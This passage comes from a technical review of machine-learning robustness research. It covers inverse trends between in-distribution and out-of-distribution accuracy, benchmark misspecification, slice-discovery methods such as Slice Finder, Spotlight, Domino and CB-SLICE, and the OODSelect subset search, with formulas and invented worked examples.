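Here h is the list of features that the fixed network computes for one training image, and g_i is the output of copy i for its highest-scoring class. The gradient of g_i shows which features that output is most sensitive to. If two copies are sensitive to the same features, the product of their gradients is positive and the penalty grows. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10, which gave a wide range of ID accuracies, and obtained another 24,000 models.

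Among the ordinarily trained models, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. This trend was easy to overlook because the models' ID accuracies were close together, but the more diverse models covered a wider range and made it obvious. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell. When the team kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten starting networks in one plot, the falling trends disappeared and Wenzel and colleagues' vertical line reappeared.

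This explains why choosing models by ID accuracy misses the best OOD models. Researchers often save a network after each epoch and keep the version with the highest ID accuracy. If OOD accuracy peaks earlier, they discard the version that does best on the new source. They also plot only the versions they kept, so they never see that OOD accuracy was higher earlier in training and have no reason to doubt the rule.

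Teney and colleagues found inverse trends to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. On two of them, waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) and WildTime-arXiv (scientific papers from different years), the epochs with the highest ID accuracy clearly differed from those with the highest OOD accuracy. They also found inverse trends in other researchers' published results, including results on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another.

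These experiments establish that inverse trends occur on real data, but they don't measure how common such trends are, because the team looked for them and, on Camelyon, used a method designed to produce unusual models. The trend was also hard to see for some of the starting networks. The result is difficult to use in practice because choosing the best OOD model directly requires labelled data from the new source, which developers often don't have. Teney and colleagues concede that no reliable method exists for finding the models with high OOD accuracy.

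### Wrong labels in the training data

Sanyal and colleagues changed the training data instead. In one experiment on Coloured MNIST, the label was whether the digit is below 5, and colour partly predicted the label. They made some of the training labels wrong and trained small networks until they fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

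They repeated this with satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world, training more than 400 models in all. The label noise had a probability of 0.5. The trend was inverse for networks that fitted the noisy labels perfectly and positive for those that fitted clean labels perfectly. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks trained on noisy labels but stopped before fitting them all.

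In the proposed mechanism, nothing relevant in a mislabeled image explains its label, so a network has to fit the label using incidental details that distinguish that image from the others. It therefore gives a little weight to many irrelevant "nuisance" features. These small contributions mostly cancel within the training source, but in a new source many nuisance features can change at once, and the contributions can add up.

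Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and chooses the positive class if the total score is above 0. They assume that the new source changes only nuisance features, each independently of the others, and set three conditions:

- every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of at least τ and at most M in size;
- on average the shift pushes against these weights, by at least γ per unit of weight;
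- no positive score exceeds τγk, where k is the number of nuisance features used.

If C is the largest positive score and σ limits the random variation in each feature's shift, then an input with a positive score changes class with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Suppose a classifier uses 1,000 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the new source moves each one by 0.2 on average in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The score falls by 20 on average. If no score was above 10, Γ is 5 and each positive input has at least a 99% chance of changing class. With 100 such features, the average fall is 2, and an input with a score of 10 would almost certainly keep its class.

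More training data doesn't necessarily improve OOD accuracy. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more of them, so the network must use more nuisance features to fit them all. In the team's simulations, larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

The result depends heavily on the second condition, since a shift in the direction of the weights would make positive inputs safer. Sanyal and colleagues answer that a mixed shift will usually harm one of the two classes. A label noise probability of 0.5 is also far higher than in most curated benchmarks. The experiments suggest that shortcuts aren't a full explanation either, since the artificial correlation alone didn't reverse the trend in either image dataset. The team reports evidence that noise alone didn't reverse it either.

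### When a benchmark can detect a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a positive line mostly counts against a benchmark. If a benchmark is meant to test whether models avoid spurious features, a model that ignores these features should beat one that uses them. They call a benchmark misspecified when this fails, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives such a condition, which is that in the OOD data the spurious correlation must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

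An invented example shows why "weak enough" matters. Let the label be +1 or −1, and give each input a core feature and a spurious feature. Each equals the label times its strength, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In training both strengths are 1. One model uses the core feature alone, and a second adds the two features together. If the spurious feature has strength s in the new source, the first model's accuracy there is Φ(1) and the second's is Φ((1 + s)/√2):

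| Strength of the spurious feature | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 87% |
| 0 | 84% | 76% |
| −0.6 (reversed) | 84% | 61% |

The two models tie at a strength of about 0.41. The spurious correlation can therefore be more than halved in a new source, and the model that relies on it can still do better. Adding noise to the spurious feature has the same effect as lowering the strength. With the strength still at 1, the second model does worse once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 1.7.

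In the first two rows, the model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, which is the pattern seen in accuracy on the line. In the last two rows, that model has lower OOD accuracy. According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, yet they found that most leading OOD datasets still show it. On this account, ordinary training does well in DomainBed because using every available correlation raises accuracy on its tests, so those results are poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

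The argument is a convincing reason not to be reassured by a positive line. As a test of individual benchmarks, though, it depends on which models are included, as the line itself does. Suppose the example had a third, badly trained model with 60% accuracy on both sources, and the spurious feature had strength 0 in the new source. The three models would have ID accuracies of 60%, 84% and 92%, and OOD accuracies of 60%, 84% and 76%. Their Pearson correlation after the probit transform would be about 0.7, even though this benchmark correctly ranks the core-feature model above the one with the shortcut. As the third model shows, differences in general competence can hide the effect of a shortcut.

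A benchmark can lack a clear line for reasons unrelated to spurious features, so the absence of a line does not prove that the benchmark is good either. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy varied much more between models when the test set consisted of many near-copies of a few images. They suggest that similar patches from the same slides may contribute to the scatter on Camelyon.

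Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the research, summarises the advice that researchers should prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and look for ways of selecting models that reflect the intended use. In the article, Salaudeen calls benchmarks with accuracy on the line "inappropriate in a variety of settings, including medical diagnosis and bias detection". The paper recommends that designers of new benchmarks look for natural interventions, where an outside event such as a pandemic changes the data. Given the two caveats above, the absence of accuracy on the line is best treated as a first filter, followed by a check that a specific shortcut fails in the new data.

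Such a check is possible in question answering, because researchers have already documented several shortcuts that models use. Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found that OOD question-answering datasets differ greatly in how well they reveal these shortcuts. A shortcut that works on the training data can also work on a dataset from a different source. Similarly, X-rays from a second hospital would not reveal a model's reliance on chest drains if most of that hospital's pneumothorax patients also had drains.

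### Whole datasets and their parts

These studies evaluate a whole dataset or a population of models. Miller and colleagues fit lines to total accuracies, while Teney and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues change the models or their training data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues classify benchmarks as well specified or misspecified. But the trend over a dataset is a weighted average of the trends over its parts, so a positive trend only shows that harmful shortcuts don't dominate the total. A misspecified benchmark can still contain many examples on which a shortcut fails.

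Teney and colleagues mention early work by Kaplun and colleagues, who found a subset of CIFAR images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which accuracy falls as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. Salaudeen and colleagues later proposed selecting subsets of existing benchmarks to obtain out-of-distribution (OOD) sets without accuracy on the line. Neither a fitted line nor a conclusion about the whole benchmark identifies which examples belong in such a subset.

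## Finding groups of errors made by one model

Finding the examples that an average conceals requires searching individual results. Most methods search the results of a single model, which form one row of the correctness matrix, whereas OODSelect searches over a population of models. The single-model methods look for slices, which are groups of examples that share a describable property and on which the model does worse than on average, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Which method to use depends mainly on what the user knows about each example besides its label.

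### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Some datasets record attributes of each example, such as a patient's age or the hour at which a camera took a photograph. One could compute the error rate for every combination of these attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen attributes with ten values each give 150 single values, 10,500 pairs and 455,000 triples. Many of these groups contain so few examples that their error rates mostly reflect chance.

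Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present a search tool called Slice Finder. It works with a loss, a number that is higher the worse a prediction is. The loss can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For each candidate slice S, Slice Finder compares the average loss on S with the average loss on S′, the rest of the data. The difference has to pass two tests. One concerns its size relative to the spread of the losses, called the effect size:

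$$\varphi = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(\bar{\ell}_S - \bar{\ell}_{S'})}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}.$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average loss on a group and σ² is the variance of the losses in it. An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The user chooses a threshold T that the effect size must reach.

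The other test asks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses Welch's t, which also depends on the numbers of examples n_S and n_S′:

$$t = \frac{\bar{\ell}_S - \bar{\ell}_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/n_S + \sigma_{S'}^2/n_{S'}}}.$$

The search begins with single attribute values and reports those that pass both tests, taking the largest first. It then adds one more attribute value to each slice that failed and tests the results the same way. It doesn't subdivide a slice it has already reported, since the subdivisions would be smaller and harder to describe. The search stops once it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

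Suppose an invented classifier is tested on 1,000 camera-trap photographs. The dataset records whether each picture was taken by day or at night and whether the animal is near or far. The error rate is 50% for far animals at night and 10% for everything else:

| Slice | Photographs | Error rate | Error rate on the rest | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 400 | 20% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Far | 300 | 23% | 10% | 0.36 |
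| Night and far | 100 | 50% | 10% | 0.97 |

With T at 0.4, neither "night" nor "far" passes the threshold, so the search combines them and finds the right group. If T is 0.25, the search reports "night" and "far" separately and never tests the combination that causes the errors. A more sensitive threshold can therefore give a less accurate diagnosis. DivExplorer, which Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis introduced in 2021, avoids this by examining every combination that covers at least a chosen share of the data. It would list all three slices, but the user would have a longer list to read.

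The significance test gives little protection against tiny slices. If losses have the same variance inside and outside a slice, and the slice is small compared with the rest of the data, t is roughly the effect size times the square root of the number of examples in the slice. An effect size of 0.4 reaches the usual 5% level with only 17 examples. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines a significance threshold with a minimum size. The minimum also shortens the search, because every subdivision of a slice that is too small is also too small.

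Testing many slices creates false alarms. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 34%. Slice Finder limits them with α-investing, a procedure that starts with a small allowance for false alarms. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each statistically significant result adds to it. This keeps the expected number of false alarms below a chosen fraction of the expected number of significant results. Slice Finder tests the largest slices first because they are the most likely to give significant results and replenish the allowance.

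Chung and colleagues ran Slice Finder on census data for about 30,000 people, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The five slices it returned were married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463, 0.52), wives (1,406, 0.46) and two groups who each shared an exact amount of capital gains (94, 0.87, and 67, 0.94). The husbands and wives are presumably almost the same people as the married group, so the list describes about three groups. The model's loss may be higher for married people only because their incomes are harder to predict from the recorded attributes, so the higher loss doesn't prove that the model handles them badly.

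### Clustering learned representations

Most image collections have no such attributes, so the search needs another measure of similarity between examples. A neural network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, and the last list before the output is often used as the input's representation. Inputs with similar representations tend to share features that the network uses. For example, photos of birds over water may have similar representations even though nobody recorded the background.

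GEORGE, a method that Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, uses this as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and save the representation of every example.
2. Reduce each representation to two numbers, so that the examples become points on a plane.
3. Within each class, group nearby points into clusters. Choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
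4. Treat the clusters as unlabelled subclasses and train a new classifier that gives more weight to the subclasses with the highest loss.

Someone who only wants to find errors can skip GEORGE's retraining step and inspect its highest-loss clusters. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) did this to compare GEORGE with their own method. They point out that GEORGE can't find problems that span several classes, because it clusters each class separately. It also failed on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where it had only 50 images per class to cluster.

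### Moving a spotlight towards high loss

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It looks for one region of representation space in which the average loss is high. The region is a ball with a soft edge, and each example gets a weight according to its distance from the centre:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\,\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right).$$

Here x_i is the representation of example i, μ is the centre of the ball, and τ determines its width. An example at the centre has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. If ℓ_i is the loss on example i and S is a minimum size, the objective is

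$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\; \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

The sum on the left is the weighted average loss inside the spotlight. Without the size condition, the best solution would be a tiny ball around the example with the highest loss.

The computer finds μ and τ by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing both in the direction that raises the objective fastest. Write L for the current weighted average loss and K for the total weight. Leaving the size condition aside, the gradients are

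$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{2\tau}{K}\sum_{i:\,k_i>0}(\ell_i - L)(x_i-\mu), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,k_i>0}(\ell_i - L)\,\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2.$$

The centre moves towards examples with above-average loss and away from those with below-average loss. If the low-loss examples are mostly near the edge, τ rises and the ball shrinks to exclude them. The ball can move, grow and shrink, but it can't stretch to fit an elongated group.

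The method replaces the strict size condition with a penalty that applies when the total weight falls below S + w, where w is a margin. The spotlight starts wide enough to cover the whole dataset. Over 5,000 steps, w falls from N − S, where N is the number of examples, to 5% of S, so the spotlight can move to a promising area before it becomes small. To find another spotlight, the method reduces each example's loss in proportion to its weight in the previous spotlight, then repeats the search.

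The user has to choose S. The team tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights contained too few examples to show a common theme, and the examples in the largest were too varied. The team settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

In one experiment, a network predicted perceived gender from photographs in FairFace, a collection of 100,000 faces. The first five spotlights contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The network had no access to labels for age or race. The images with the highest individual losses had no clear theme. The faces in each of GEORGE's three worst clusters shared a gender label but little else.

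The spotlight method's advantage over a plain list of the worst errors was clearest on 20,000 Amazon reviews, which a sentiment classifier trained only on English sentences classified as positive or negative. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a high star rating. The first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. Spanish reviews lie close together in representation space, while mislabelled reviews can be about anything and are probably scattered across it. Results on question answering and chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

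### Grouping errors and attaching a phrase

A spotlight has no description, so the user has to work out what its examples have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method of the same name that adds a description automatically, using vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP turns each image or phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that an image's embedding is close to those of phrases that describe it.

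Domino first computes an embedding z_i for each image. It then assumes that the data come from a fixed number of overlapping groups and searches for the groups that make the observed data most likely. This is called a mixture model. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The outer sum runs over the n images and the inner sum over the m groups. The other symbols mean the following:

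- P(S_j) is the share of the data in group j.
- P(z_i | S_j) is the probability density of the image's embedding in group j. Each group has a normal distribution with its own centre and spread.
- P(y_i | S_j) is the frequency in group j of the image's correct class y_i.
- P(ŷ_i | S_j) is the frequency in group j of the class ŷ_i that the classifier predicted for the image.
- γ controls how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

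When γ is 0, the method becomes ordinary clustering by appearance. Suppose a classifier detects a collapsed lung in one X-ray but misses one in another X-ray that looks almost the same. If 90% of the predictions in one group are "normal" but only 10% in another, this difference makes the missed case 9 times as likely to belong to the first group when γ is 1, and 81 times as likely when γ is 2. A high γ therefore separates the missed case from the detected one despite their similar appearance.

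The fitting procedure alternates between calculating each image's probability of belonging to each group and updating the groups' centres, spreads and frequencies to match. The objective rewards groups with consistent labels and predictions, not groups with high error rates. A group can still consist mostly of errors, for example when its usual label is "collapsed lung" and its usual prediction is "normal". The user has to separate such groups from those on which the classifier is usually right.

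To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, weighted by membership, and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. From a large list of candidate phrases, it then picks the one that best matches the remaining difference:

$$\arg\max_{t}\; z_t \cdot (\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}),$$

where z_t is the embedding of phrase t. The subtraction is necessary because the best phrase for a group of bird pictures would otherwise probably be "bird". Without the class average, a phrase for the background has a better chance of coming first.

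### Testing on planted slices

Methods are hard to score on real errors because nobody knows all the true slices, so researchers create some artificially. Chung and colleagues picked random slices of a dataset and flipped half of the labels in each. Slice Finder recovered these slices better than a decision tree, which divides the data into groups that can't overlap. Ordinary clustering did much worse. On the real data, clusters of similar examples had an average effect size of around 0, so similar examples don't necessarily share an unusual error rate.

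Eyuboglu and colleagues built a much larger test with 1,235 settings based on ordinary photographs, celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. For each setting, they chose a property with known labels and changed the training data by making the property rare (1% to 10% of a class), correlating it with the class label, or corrupting 1% to 30% of the class labels of examples that had it. They kept the trained model only if its accuracy was clearly lower on the planted slice. They then gave the slice discovery method the data and the model, but not the property.

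A trained model may have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one would look wrong. The team therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random.

The usual score is precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. If the method returns several slices, the best match counts. Domino found only 36% of the planted slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its first phrase named the slice correctly in 35% of settings.

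The tests also showed which parts of Domino helped:

- **The embedding.** On ordinary photographs with simulated models, CLIP embeddings gave an average precision at 10 of 0.57, 9 points more than BiT, a network trained on images alone. With trained models, there was no difference between CLIP and BiT, but both beat the classifier's own representations by nearly 15 points. That is a problem for GEORGE and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own representations. The gap was much smaller when the planted problem was a correlation, probably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut also represents it.
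- **The mixture model.** On rare and mislabelled slices of photographs, it reached 0.64, about twice the score of GEORGE's clustering applied to the same embeddings. On correlation slices, however, a very simple method did better. It just sorted the images by correct class and predicted class. If a classifier relies on chest drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses have no drain, so a plain list of misses is already a fairly pure slice.

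Precision at 10 has two weaknesses. Because only the best match counts, returning more slices raises the score by chance. If 5% of the data belong to the planted slice, one random group of ten has an expected precision of 0.05, but the best of 20 random groups averages about 0.2. The score also ignores everything ranked below the top ten. A high-scoring slice may therefore contain mostly irrelevant data, which may not matter to a user who reads only ten examples but would matter to someone who retrains a model on the whole slice.

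### Named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) evaluates complete slices as well as their ten top-ranked images. For an ordinary network on the waterbirds dataset, Domino's precision at 10 was 0.53, but only 5% of the images in its complete slices belonged to the planted group.

CB-SLICE applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named properties, or concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method uses only the images that the model gets wrong. It sets one predicted concept at a time to present or absent and measures how much the class prediction changes. A mixture model then groups errors that have similar predictions for the concepts with the largest effect. To describe a group, CB-SLICE changes the concepts again and picks those that most affect whether an image belongs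 to the group. The description therefore comes from the concepts that the model used to make its prediction, rather than from a separate image-text model.

The precision at 10 for concept bottleneck models whose concepts were trained first was:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
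| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

CelebA contains celebrity portraits, MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and the task in MNIST-Sum is to add two handwritten digits. HiBug2 generates attributes for each image and then searches their combinations, much as Slice Finder searches combinations of recorded attributes.

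The comparison favours CB-SLICE in one respect, because its concept lists include the background for waterbirds and, for MNIST-Sum, the colour that defines one of the planted slices. GEORGE and Spotlight have to find these properties without being told what they are. The scores therefore show how well CB-SLICE works when somebody has already annotated the relevant concept. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that missing or unreliable concepts may make it less effective.

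Spotlight's scores near zero are surprising, given the convincing groups it found among the faces and reviews. Konforti and colleagues suggest that a high loss alone doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. A spotlight may also contain a real weakness other than the planted one, which would count as a miss.

### Individual objects within a picture

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. A street scene may contain ten cars the detector finds and one bicycle it misses, so labelling the whole picture "wrong" loses most of the information. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for slices made up of individual objects rather than whole pictures.

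The method first uses a language model to generate descriptions of conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night". More descriptions come from automatic captions of the actual images. A vision-language model then receives each object's location and a description, and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the description fits. The score is the probability of "yes" after rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1.

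GH-ESD keeps a description if objects that match it better are also more likely to cause errors. It sorts the objects by match score and fits a straight line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows. The description passes if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, so one steep window is enough even if errors become rarer elsewhere. A rank correlation with a significance test gave almost the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.78 against 0.77).

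No suitable benchmark existed, so they made one from more than 12,000 images. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects exactly, and collected the errors. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to them. On the detection part of the benchmark, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It gave the user 102 slices to read, while HiBug2 gave 3,666. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's slices relevant to a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

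HiBug2 has difficulty with relations between objects. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" do not show which object hides the other, as the slice description "bicycle partially hidden by a person" does. This slice also helped repair a detector. Fine-tuning the detector on all training images with bicycles raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while giving more weight to images that matched the slice raised it to 33.6.

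### Asking a person which errors belong together

Often someone has noticed a few similar mistakes and wants to find the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that said Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A person who suspects this can judge whether another error fits the pattern, but can't read through thousands of errors.

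Active slice discovery starts with a few examples that a person has marked as inside or outside the slice. A small classifier learns the difference from a language model's internal representations of these examples. The method then selects the example the classifier is least certain about, because labeling it is likely to improve the classifier. The person marks whether that example belongs to the slice, and the classifier trains again with the new label.

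The experiments used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset and representations from Llama 3.1 8B. The dataset's existing labels apparently took the place of a person. On a slice called "disagree", which is based on readers' reactions, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Choosing uncertain examples worked better than choosing at random. Slices based on mentions of a group, such as women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because particular words identify them. With a simpler classifier, results on "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved before 1,000 labels.

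These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many comments belong to each slice. If 80% of the test comments were outside a slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 80%. The experiment also measured only how well the classifier recognised membership, so it didn't show that the language model made more mistakes on the comments in each slice.

### Comparing language models and testing changes

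The same kind of search can compare two models. For data with recorded attributes, Chung and colleagues suggest replacing the loss in Slice Finder with the new model's loss minus the old model's. The search then finds slices where performance would get worse after an update, even if the average improves.

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how much probability two language models give to each actual next word in ordinary text. It describes each word in its context with 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding from another language model, and the last two are the probabilities from the models under comparison. It scales up the two probabilities to make up 70% of the total magnitude, because the other 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh them.

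A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 features and approximates each word's 770 numbers from the roughly 50 features active for that word. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects the words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a description of each remaining feature and checks it in a second round.

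Tjuatja and Neubig applied this to about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. The overall measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9, much worse than the 9.9 of the version without chat training. Yet the chat version better predicted text with 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two, including several kinds of narrative style and common phrases. Similarly, the 13B version of Llama 2 had a lower perplexity than the 7B version but predicted tab characters in stories less well. The number of features doesn't measure how much text they cover, so the chat version isn't necessarily better on most of the data.

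To check whether the differences also affect what the models write, Tjuatja and Neubig compared 500 texts from Llama 2 13B with 500 from OLMo 2 13B. They tested eight predictions, including that Llama 2 would use more quotation marks, and six of the differences were statistically significant.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applies slices to systems that use a language model to fix software bugs. Developers would like to know what got worse after each change to the model or its instructions, without running every test again. CASPER uses the system's logs to group tests that the system handled in similar ways and mostly passed or mostly failed. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. The team reports that this ranking found the affected groups significantly better than a random order.

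### Whether people can use the output

A high precision at 10 doesn't guarantee that a person can look at the ten examples and say what is wrong with the model. The Slice Finder and Domino papers both leave controlled user studies for future work. Developers' experience suggests that spotting what the examples share is harder for text than for images. In the Amazon reviews, d'Eon and colleagues found it difficult to see a pattern by reading the examples with the highest weights, so they listed words that were unusually frequent in each spotlight. Automatic descriptions still require human judgement. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected some by hand and discarded features whose words had no common theme.

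Researchers who judge their own method's output also know what they hope to see. Ten faces share many properties by chance, and one of those properties will often seem to explain the errors. A useful study would show people the discovered slices, ask them to predict where the model fails, and check their predictions on new examples. It would also need a comparison group that sees only randomly selected errors.

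### Common failures

The same weakness often appears as several slices. For example, Slice Finder returns married people, husbands and wives as separate slices, and HiBug2 produces thousands of tag combinations. Splitting is sometimes justified, because a broad group can contain errors with different causes. For this reason, Konforti and colleagues prefer a score that rewards small, uniform slices. But a long list of overlapping slices can make one problem look like many. It also makes recall hard to measure, because someone must decide how many of the fragments count as finding the original slice.

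Methods can also merge different problems into one group. GEORGE's clusters on the face images mixed unusual camera angles, poor lighting and covered faces. Spotlight's minimum size can have the same effect. If a true slice makes up 0.5% of the data and the spotlight must cover 2%, at least three quarters of the spotlight's weight has to come from other examples. The spotlight's average loss then understates how badly the model does on the true slice.

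The most misleading failure is a description that fits the pictures but not the errors. "Landbirds on water" is an accurate description of many mistakes in waterbirds, but Konforti and colleagues found that their model classified about 80% of such images correctly. In one slice, the model had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the images with that concept show waterbirds. Size and background together explain the mistakes better than background alone. For a slice of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino's phrase step returned "man", and another method returned "native". (They applied Domino's phrase step to slices from CB-SLICE, so this isn't a test of Domino as a whole.)

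Domino chooses a description for a slice by comparing the slice with the average image of a class, without checking whether other images that fit the description also cause errors. A user can check this by collecting all examples that fit the description, including those the model gets right, and comparing their error rate with that of similar examples that don't fit. GH-ESD includes a version of this check, and rejected "very distant cars" as a slice because errors didn't rise consistently with how well the examples fit the description.

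### Choosing a method

| What the user has | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes for every example | Slice Finder or DivExplorer | Misses properties that nobody recorded |
| A network's representations and losses | Spotlight | Needs a chosen size and gives no description |
| Class labels and the ability to retrain | GEORGE | Cannot group errors across classes |
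| Predictions and a good image-text model | Domino | The phrase may not explain the errors |
| A model that predicts named concepts | CB-SLICE | Depends on a complete list of concepts |
| An object detector | GH-ESD | Finds only failures among its suggested descriptions |
| A few similar errors and a person to label more | Active slice discovery | Vague patterns need many labels |
| Two language models | BehaviorBox | Descriptions need checking by hand |
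| A language-model system that changes often | CASPER | Needs detailed logs |

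## Finding the examples on which better models do worse

OODSelect, the method of Salaudeen and colleagues, uses the results of many models instead of one to search for a subset of OOD examples, of a chosen size, on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. It needs no recorded attributes, representations or captions, so it works on online comments and tissue slides as well as photographs.

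Test designers have long studied how to pick questions from an exam so that the score on the shorter exam predicts some outside criterion as well as possible. *A Note on Item Selection for Maximum Validity* (Green, 1951) discusses procedures for doing this. In OODSelect, the models are the candidates, the OOD examples are the questions, and ID accuracy is the outside criterion, but the goal is to find the most negative correlation instead of the most positive.

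### The procedure

1. Train many varied models on the same ID data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data, and record in the correctness matrix which OOD examples it gets right.
3. Split the models at random into 60% for the search, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test.
4. Choose a subset size S.
5. Using the search models, look for the S examples on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation. Use the validation models to choose between search settings, and calculate the final correlation on the test models.
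6. Repeat this for other sizes, from ten examples up to the whole OOD set.
7. Keep the largest subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower.

Step 3 splits the models, not the examples, so the final test shows whether the trend on the selected examples also holds for models that weren't used to select them. The search runs separately for each subset size, so a larger subset doesn't have to contain the smaller ones.

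Salaudeen and colleagues recommend the −0.3 rule as a convention and warn that it can produce very small or noisy subsets, as it does on PACS. There may also be no subset of the chosen size with a negative correlation.

### Six photographs and four models

The search is easiest to follow on an invented matrix with four models and six photographs:

| Model | ID accuracy | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Photo 6 |
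|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The models get 33%, 50%, 67% and 67% of the six photos right, and the correlation with ID accuracy is +0.94. (All correlations in this example use plain accuracies, because 0% and 100% have no finite probit value.) On photos 5 and 6 alone, the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 50% and 0%, and the correlation is −0.94. If S is 2, OODSelect should find this pair.

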